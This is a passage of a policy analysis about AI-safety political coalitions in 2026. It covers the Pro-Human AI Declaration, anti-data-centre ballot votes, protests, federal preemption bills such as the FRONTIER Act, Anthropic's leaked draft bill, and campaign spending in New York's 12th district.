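The Future of Life Institute wanted an alliance that could state what it supported as well as what it opposed. In January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel at the invitation of Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, who had tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. They had not known who else would be there. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union officials, and Trump supporters sharing a room with progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

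Nobody from the AI industry was invited. When the institute drew up principles for AI research in 2017, its supporters included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky, who works at the institute, told Nguyen that corporate interests always ended up dominating such events. Whether or not the institute intended it, leaving the companies out also addressed the old complaint that AI safety was too close to them.

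*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared on 4 March and contains 33 principles. Different members of the alliance could each find something they had wanted for years:

- Parents' groups got a demand that developers test chatbots before release, as drug companies test medicines, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.
- Unions got a commitment to share AI's economic benefits broadly.
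- Religious groups got protection for religious practice and faith communities, and a refusal to grant AI systems legal personhood.
- Advocates who fear a catastrophe got off switches, a ban on systems designed to replicate or improve themselves autonomously, and a prohibition on superintelligence in almost the same words as the institute's statement of October 2025.

The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. This proposal could appeal to nearly everyone present because none of them ran an AI company that could expose them to those penalties.

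This looks like an exchange of support, although nobody Nguyen interviewed described a trade. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped draft the text, told Nguyen that her union might have pushed legislators on child safety on its own, but that legislators would be much more nervous if other unions, churches and some political opponents joined in. Participants were surprised at how easily they agreed, and even the least popular principle won the approval of 94 percent of those present. That figure covers only the principles in the final text, so it can't show how much the organisers had already removed or softened.

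The declaration doesn't mention racial bias or discrimination, the subjects on which AI ethics was built. It also omits climate change, data centres, copyright and collective bargaining. Conservatives and progressives disagree sharply about several of these subjects, which may explain why they are missing. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, told Nguyen that the group had quickly agreed that AI alone shouldn't control lethal weapons. The published text bars AI from controlling weapons of mass destruction but has no principle on other weapons.

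The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of America's largest union federation, tried to fill some of the gaps. It supported "the spirit of" the principles but attached its own statement, in which it added copyright, civil rights and stronger bargaining rights and warned against assuming that people have to adopt AI. The separate statement suggests that the institute did not agree with everything in the declaration.

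The text also has the vagueness that worried Stix and Maas. A legislator could turn its demand for an off switch into a bill fairly quickly, but a progressive who takes "shared prosperity" to mean higher taxes and a conservative who takes it to mean lower ones could both sign.

The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists among the early supporters Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. By 5 December the list had grown to 908 individuals and 313 organisations. One of the individuals is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

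The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters. Asked to choose, 80 percent wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10 percent wanted fast, lightly regulated AI. The wording somewhat favored the declaration, because few people would say they didn't want humans in charge. A more useful result is that 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone had proved it safe.

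In February, the institute had begun an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states held Senate elections in November, but as a charity the institute couldn't endorse candidates. The declaration has given its signatories a common vocabulary and a mailing list. None of them had to promise money, votes or staff, so the number of names is weak evidence of how many would help with a campaign.

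### The walkout of October 2026

People who wanted stronger action than a declaration could join the National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October. Irreplaceable, a group launched only in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions, organised the walkout. KQED reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses.

Irreplaceable at first listed 18 partners for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* and later had 22. They included Stop the AI Race, which campaigns on the danger from advanced AI; the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, from the environmental movement; the union National Nurses United; the Women's March; and Public Citizen, which had also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

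These groups agreed on who was to blame. Irreplaceable wanted "the people", not the chief executives of technology companies, to decide the future of AI. It blamed the companies for stolen work, lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage, and for a race that might kill everyone. A nurse and a climate activist can act together despite having different main worries if they blame the same companies. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as expected topics for speakers in Boston.

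The organisers' website also quoted warnings of extinction from people who worked at the leading companies, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In 2023 critics had said that such warnings were good publicity for the companies, but Irreplaceable presented them as confessions. Groups that had never campaigned about superintelligence could repeat them without having to judge the science.

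The partners didn't settle what a freeze would mean. According to KQED, protesters wanted a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it. That demand doesn't specify which systems would stop, who would check or what would end the pause. Food & Water Watch might be content if companies stopped building data centres, while Stop the AI Race would presumably want training to stop even in a centre that ran on solar power and recycled water.

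The 22 partners also include no conservative groups, and one, Schools Drop ICE, opposes the agency that carries out Trump's deportations. Adding more left-wing causes makes it easier to draw a crowd on a college campus but harder to win over the Republican senators who decided the fight over state laws.

Turnout was modest, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If 50 rallies had each drawn that many, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. Irreplaceable's model is the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. It credits that rally with making Washington and Moscow step back from the brink, which gives the rally too much credit. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze in 1983, but neither government froze its arsenal, and the treaty that abolished a class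 of missiles came four years later. The freeze campaign did have the advantage of a precise demand, that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

Congress has not adopted a freeze on AI. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the leading companies three weeks after the walkout, but the timing doesn't show that the walkout led to the lawsuit.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has brought left and right together with much less planning. Chow and Booth's *The People vs AI* describes how nearly 200 activists from both parties gathered in Virginia, the state with the most data centres, to share their fears about what the buildings would do to their surroundings. Neighbours don't need a theory of AI to agree that they don't want a data centre near their homes. One may be worried about electricity bills, another about wells or noise, and a third about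 what the computers will do.

The campaign against data centres is the clearest case of people supporting the same demand for different reasons, and it has won more votes than any other campaign about AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and listed utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' complaints.

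The demand doesn't address AI itself, because limiting where a company may build doesn't restrict what it may train. The company can also often find another county. For people who fear a catastrophe, the votes would matter directly only if so many places refused construction that computing power became scarce or much more expensive. Even then, the shortage would affect hospitals and online shops as well as frontier models. The indirect effect may be larger, because politicians have now seen people vote on something connected with AI, which polls had given them little reason to expect.

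Some organisations are trying to connect local fights over data centres with national ones. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, part of its guide to data-centre policy, urges legislators to resist preemption. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centres. One sign outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". It isn't yet clear whether voters who have defeated a local data centre go on to care about what happens inside data centres elsewhere.

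### Two marches in London

British campaigners have been slower to combine. PauseAI marched in November 2026 to demand a moratorium on advanced AI, according to Mills. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion held their own march behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026), an approving report in Socialist Worker, described a protest against AI's dominance over ordinary people's lives.

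Pull The Plug invited people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. Its form didn't offer a bloc for people worried about extinction, though one would have fitted in easily enough. It argued that AI was already hurting women, trans people and ethnic minorities more than others, and it wanted democratic oversight. These are old concerns of AI ethics, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration left them out.

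Both groups want binding rules and think governments have left too many decisions to the companies. But a moratorium on advanced models would do little about surveillance cameras that are already running, and stronger copyright law wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. American groups with equally different aims came together when Congress threatened to take away something they were all using. The British government hasn't given its critics a similar shared threat to oppose.

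### Which alliances lasted?

Humans First tried to bring left and right into one membership group, but the attempt lasted only about a month. The group held a public meeting in a New York church in March 2026, where NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* found AI company engineers alongside neighbours worried about electricity prices. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would have required a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots, but its organisers barely mentioned it. Some people oppose the bill because they object to age checks and digital identity cards, and Spitfire News noted that the organisers avoided those subjects.

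A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader, Amy Kremer, who helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that the two sides used different words and worked in completely different ways. Some Trump allies suspected instead that the conservative label was a disguise, because the group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety with early money from Open Philanthropy. Kremer said she had taken no money from Open Philanthropy's main funder.

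Both halves kept campaigning. In May more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Jeremy Ornstein, a former Sunrise Movement activist who had helped organise the New York meeting, joined Irreplaceable and led its rally outside OpenAI in October. The two halves now pressure different politicians, and neither has to defend the other's allies.

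The alliance against preemption lasted longer. It won twice in about five months. Its members kept their own names, staff and reasons for opposing preemption, and had to agree only that they opposed it. This would be much harder to repeat if a federal bill offered some of them what they wanted.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration has kept gaining signatures for nine months, but most of its signatories haven't had to do anything difficult together. Public Citizen signed the declaration, joined the walkout and went to court within a year, which makes it the clearest example of an organisation that has moved from one alliance to the next. Irreplaceable was less than four months old in early December, and its partners had not yet faced a bill that would help some of them and not others.

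## What does a broad coalition cost?

The groups that defeated preemption twice in 2025 gave up little by refusing it, because Congress was offering them almost nothing in return. That changed on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that combined new federal rules for frontier models with a three-year freeze on many state AI laws. Advocates who feared a catastrophe stood to gain from the deal, but their allies in unions, parents' groups and the arts mostly stood to lose.

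### The Great American AI Act

The sponsors wanted comments on the draft before introducing a formal bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte had supported the failed 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to act.

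Three of the draft's provisions mattered most for catastrophic risk:

- Developers would publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much as California and New York already required, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the plans.
- Federally licensed auditors would regularly judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would get $100 million a year and the power to write binding rules.

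Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. Bullock, a lawyer who also co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, thought state laws couldn't do the same job. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a plan so general that it contains little information. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could take away a lax auditor's licence.

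In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Some commentators thought this covered only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected judges to read it more broadly, because they have tended to consider a law's effects as well as its stated subject. The Supreme Court once struck down part of a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. Likewise, a company might be able to comply with a state ban on chatbots sexualising children only by changing how it trains the chatbots. On this broader reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly Idaho's law on children and chatbots.

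Bullock worried even more about laws that states hadn't yet written, because states would be unable to respond if AI became more dangerous in 2027 or 2028. He concluded that Congress should fix the draft and that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

### The campaign against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, announced advertisements in Trahan's district three days before she published the draft (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). ARI had already launched a petition with Public Citizen, Encode and local branches of the progressive network Indivisible, among others, and more than 4,000 people had signed it. When the draft appeared, ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that it turned a floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling" (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte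 Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*).

In *The Flood*, Leicht objected that the advertisements ignored what the draft would do for safety. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Viewers could easily have concluded that Trahan was about to abolish laws that protect children. On Bullock's reading, the draft could have that result but wouldn't necessarily. Voters couldn't yet read the safety provisions, which partly excuses ARI for not mentioning them. But the timing also suggests that ARI would have opposed almost any preemption, however good the rest of the bill was.

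The coalition made a fuller case in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), an 18 June letter to congressional leaders. Its more than 130 signatories included the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America West, Common Sense Media and many smaller groups for parents, musicians and survivors of trafficking. Very few worked mainly on catastrophic risk. The signatories argued, as Bullock did, that almost any rule about how an AI system behaves is also one about how a company trains it. They added that preemption could work without a win in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case if the company could drag out the argument over preemption for years.

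That point about lawsuits is persuasive. The letter is weaker where it says Congress could pass the good parts of the draft by themselves "whenever it likes". Obernolte had agreed to those parts in exchange for preemption, and he would have had much less reason to accept them without it.

Opposition went well beyond the coalition. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reported a letter from legislators in 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican. Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

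### Did the allies make a deal impossible?

Leicht thinks safety groups had bet that public concern and new state laws would improve whatever Congress offered next, and had also bet on the alliance that defeated preemption in 2025. In his view, the child safety groups, unions and populists in that alliance would never give up state laws in return for rules about frontier models, so safety groups that needed them as allies couldn't accept the trade either. He warned that safety's champions might end up behaving like labor unions in disguise.

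He thought the draft bill would probably have failed whatever the coalition did. His main concern was that another politician who wanted strict rules for frontier models but disagreed with unions about copyright or jobs might look at Trahan's experience and decide to keep quiet.

The allies had good reason to refuse, however. The draft had no child safety provisions to replace the state laws it put at risk, so parents' groups would have risked losing protections for a gain that went to somebody else. To accept the deal, safety groups would have had to give up something their partners valued, and those partners would have remembered it in the next fight.

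Whether holding out made sense for the safety groups depends on what they expected to get later. Suppose the draft was worth 10 to them and a later bill would be worth 15. Ignoring the delay, holding out is the better bet if the later bill's chance of passing is more than two thirds of the draft's. Bullock thought the draft as written was worse than no bill, which makes refusing it easy. But delay also has a downside, because it prolongs the period without a law. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreigners use its new Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock took this as a sign that, without a law, the government would handle dangerous models by improvising and would give the company no due process.

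### What seven weeks changed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It kept the rules for frontier models and dropped most of what had alarmed the allies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states would lose the power to impose new duties on frontier developers in only three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing audits and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their general laws and their rules on how people use AI.

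The revised bill also gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined partly as a threat of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days and a final one for 90, and could renew the final order based on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

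Many people who had disliked the draft liked the new bill. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned against preemption in Rep. Lori Trahan's district, said it was "meaningfully better". Leicht himself thought it was worth going for. These comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise compiled by Trahan's office, so they don't show what everyone thought. The collection quotes no union.

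Leicht's claim that the coalition couldn't accept a deal therefore looks too strong, at least for its safety wing. A sponsor changed the terms, and several groups changed their position within days. In *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, Whitford (2026) attributed the narrower wording to feedback from early critics, as did the sponsors. The Hugging Face attack came to light that week, probably too late to explain much of the redrafting. Nobody can tell whether quiet criticism would have worked as well as the vigil advertisement.

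The new bargain also changed whose state laws were at risk. The draft would have taken state laws away from parents and artists so that safety advocates could have federal ones, while the FRONTIER Act mainly threatens state laws that safety advocates had won themselves. Preemption would also be permanent instead of lasting three years. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start immediately, although the federal auditing system would take years to set up. He also complained that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release. The bill does define a model as acceptably safe when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the expected value approach, with the developer making the first calculation.

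*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out a further loss that attracted less attention, the $100 million agency. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would run the system instead, and the post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". If that is right, the allies got their laws back, while the safety groups got stricter rules with fewer people to enforce them.

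Congress has not moved quickly on the bill, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft

In October safety advocates opposed a draft bill from Anthropic, a company that many of them had regarded as an ally. Anthropic had been showing the confidential draft to congressional offices, and Politico published it. The table compares the draft with the two earlier texts.

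| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Some laws on disclosure and incident reporting |
| Outside auditors | Need a federal licence | Need a federal licence | Register with the Commerce Department |
| Who could stop a dangerous model | Unclear, even after a bad audit | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |

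Anthropic's draft bill set almost the same threshold of harm for stopping a model as the FRONTIER Act, with the same figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a model and defend the order afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court first, while the model might already be in use.

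Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want officials to go through a judge, since four months earlier they had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 without doing so. A judge would also protect other developers from a president who held a grudge against them, so the proposal isn't necessarily cynical. But it fits poorly with Anthropic's own warnings about how fast a model could do damage.

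Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said that a few offices had asked what its published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill tells legislators what you are asking for. Negotiations usually work that way, because a first offer from the industry's most safety-minded company makes anything stricter look extreme.

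Safety advocates objected mainly to what was given up in exchange for the federal rules in the Great American AI Act, and few disliked the rules themselves. With Anthropic's draft, they objected to the rules as well. This difference suggests that they judged the terms of each deal rather than simply following their allies.

### Will present harms crowd out catastrophe?

Leicht worries that a broad coalition will block modest safety laws. Other advocates worry instead that it will win modest laws and never get any further.

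These advocates think that substantially reducing the danger requires drastic measures, such as a strict limit on how many advanced chips a private owner may have, or an agreement with China to pause frontier development. They argue that no politician will support such measures without understanding that companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. Listeners already tend to picture a slightly better chatbot, and talk of electricity bills makes this worse. The advocates would feel differently if they had an effective policy that was already politically feasible and needed only more supporters.

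The only present harms they object to are those with no connection to loss of control, such as a data centre draining a town's wells. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, against its developer's intentions, does have a connection, because it is a small example of a company failing to control what it built.

Alex McCoy of Humans First and John Sherman, who runs GuardRail Now, think people who fear catastrophe will make no progress on their own. McCoy told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He regards a few unaccountable billionaires as the underlying cause of lost jobs, surveillance and data centres. Sherman's main fear is extinction, but he said, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants ordinary people to explain the danger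 in their own communities, because their neighbours are more likely to trust them than a visiting researcher.

If the critics of broad coalitions are right, groups recruited through present harms will fight hard for child safety laws and then lose interest when someone proposes a limit on computing power. If McCoy and Sherman are right, bills about catastrophe will keep stalling until organisations with large memberships take them up.

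So far, arguments about catastrophic risk alone have got more of a hearing from politicians than McCoy and Sherman would expect. Trahan took up the issue because of what one model could do, and ControlAI won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians by talking about extinction. But the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed and the British government hasn't acted, which fits their prediction about laws.

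The critics' prediction has barely been tested. Unions and churches signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence, but signing it committed them to very little. A better test would be a bill that capped AI training and meant union members lost some jobs building data centres. Until Congress considers such a bill, nobody will know whether the allies meant what they signed. Advocates could learn something sooner by asking each partner privately which parts of a bill it would abandon to save the rest.

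### Money from the companies

Allies also have to trust each other's motives, which is harder when some of the money comes from the industry. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, had raised nearly $50 million by early 2026. About two fifths of that, $20 million, came from Anthropic. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic's donation cannot be spent on election advertisements, but this restriction matters less than it seems to, because using the donation for staff and polling leaves more of the other money for advertising.

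The money went into a contest with Leading the Future, the network that supports lighter rules. That network planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Transformer found that by spring it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Even by the lowest of these figures, it had considerably more money than its opponent.

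Carson is president of ARI and leads Public First Action with Chris Stewart. A union official working with ARI against preemption might reasonably ask whether Carson would hold firm if Anthropic wanted a deal. The events of 2026 are fairly reassuring. Carson's organisations opposed preemption both before and after Anthropic's gift, while Anthropic drafted a bill that included some preemption. Among that bill's critics, Hashim cited Alex Bores, the candidate on whom Public First Action had spent the most.

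Donors can influence a movement without dictating its positions, though. They affect which groups survive, which candidates get help and which subjects go unfunded. Outsiders would find this influence hard to see, and allies who already suspect the industry won't assume the best. Daniel Filan, who works at METR, said in a survey two years before Transformer's article that if people alarmed about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, an observer might think something had gone wrong.

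Leicht expected the problem to grow as stock market listings made many AI company employees rich. He wants them to fund a wide range of organisations, including conservative, progressive and pro-technology groups and even some that call for a pause, because a few large funding channels are easy for opponents to attack. He would rather safety groups argued openly than agreed on untested policies. A wider range of groups might well help with politicians who would never meet the existing ones. But many separate groups with the same few donors could look like fronts, as some of Trump's allies suspected Humans First was. For the plan to work, the new groups need to be open about their donors and free to annoy them.

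### The race in New York's 12th district

The largest test of the money was the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future set out to stop Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Public First Action had spent $13.2 million supporting him by October's count, about 18 times its average for the 14 other candidates it supported or opposed in that year's primaries. Leicht puts the figure at $19 million, which may include spending by other groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start.

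Bores was an outsider running against a favourite, so the result doesn't show that voters disliked his views on AI or that Leading the Future can defeat whomever it likes. Leicht thinks both networks lost something. The fight raised Bores's profile, but it used up a lot of money, and other politicians learned that taking a position on AI might bring millions of dollars of advertising into their district. Leicht says congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid the subject.

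Defenders of the spending argue that somebody had to show that Leading the Future could be resisted. The cryptocurrency industry's political fund was known for ending the careers of candidates it disliked, and legislators would have feared a second such fund even more if nobody had defended Bores. This is a fair argument for spending some money on him, but a weaker one for spending half the budget.

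Leicht suggests paying for more first conversations and fewer last-minute advertisements. A little money can help a politician find a way of talking about AI that suits their voters. After that, another $10 million mostly pays for ordinary campaigning, which the other side can match.

### Could AI safety become a party cause?

A high-profile loss in a Democratic primary might lead Republicans to regard AI safety as a Democratic cause. Public First Action has tried to avoid this by having a separate committee for each party, and one of its early advertisements praised the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety. Excluding its spending on Bores, it had spent about $7.4 million on Republican races by October and about $6.3 million on Democratic ones, including $3.5 million for Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Press coverage focused on Bores despite this nearly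 even split.

The coalition's own language sometimes works against that balance. In Massachusetts, Carson said that big technology companies and the Trump administration "would love to see a Democrat push forward their plan". This line is effective in a Democratic district because it turns a dispute about federal law into a question of party loyalty. But Republican allies, some of whom work for governors who oppose preemption, also hear that the plan belongs to their own party.

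For now, the parties aren't neatly divided over AI. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and a Republican administration stopped public access to Fable 5. Bullock noted in July that neither Trahan nor Obernolte seemed to have the support of their party's leaders. A House Democratic commission on AI said the pair's first draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Preemption splits the Democrats too, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

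Party conflict would do the most damage to laws that have to last. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within days of taking office, and a statute that only one party supported could lose its funding or its staff almost as quickly. Such a statute would also be hard to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans like Obernolte want uniform national rules in return for their votes, and Trahan has seen that a Democrat who agrees can face opposition from some of the party's usual allies.
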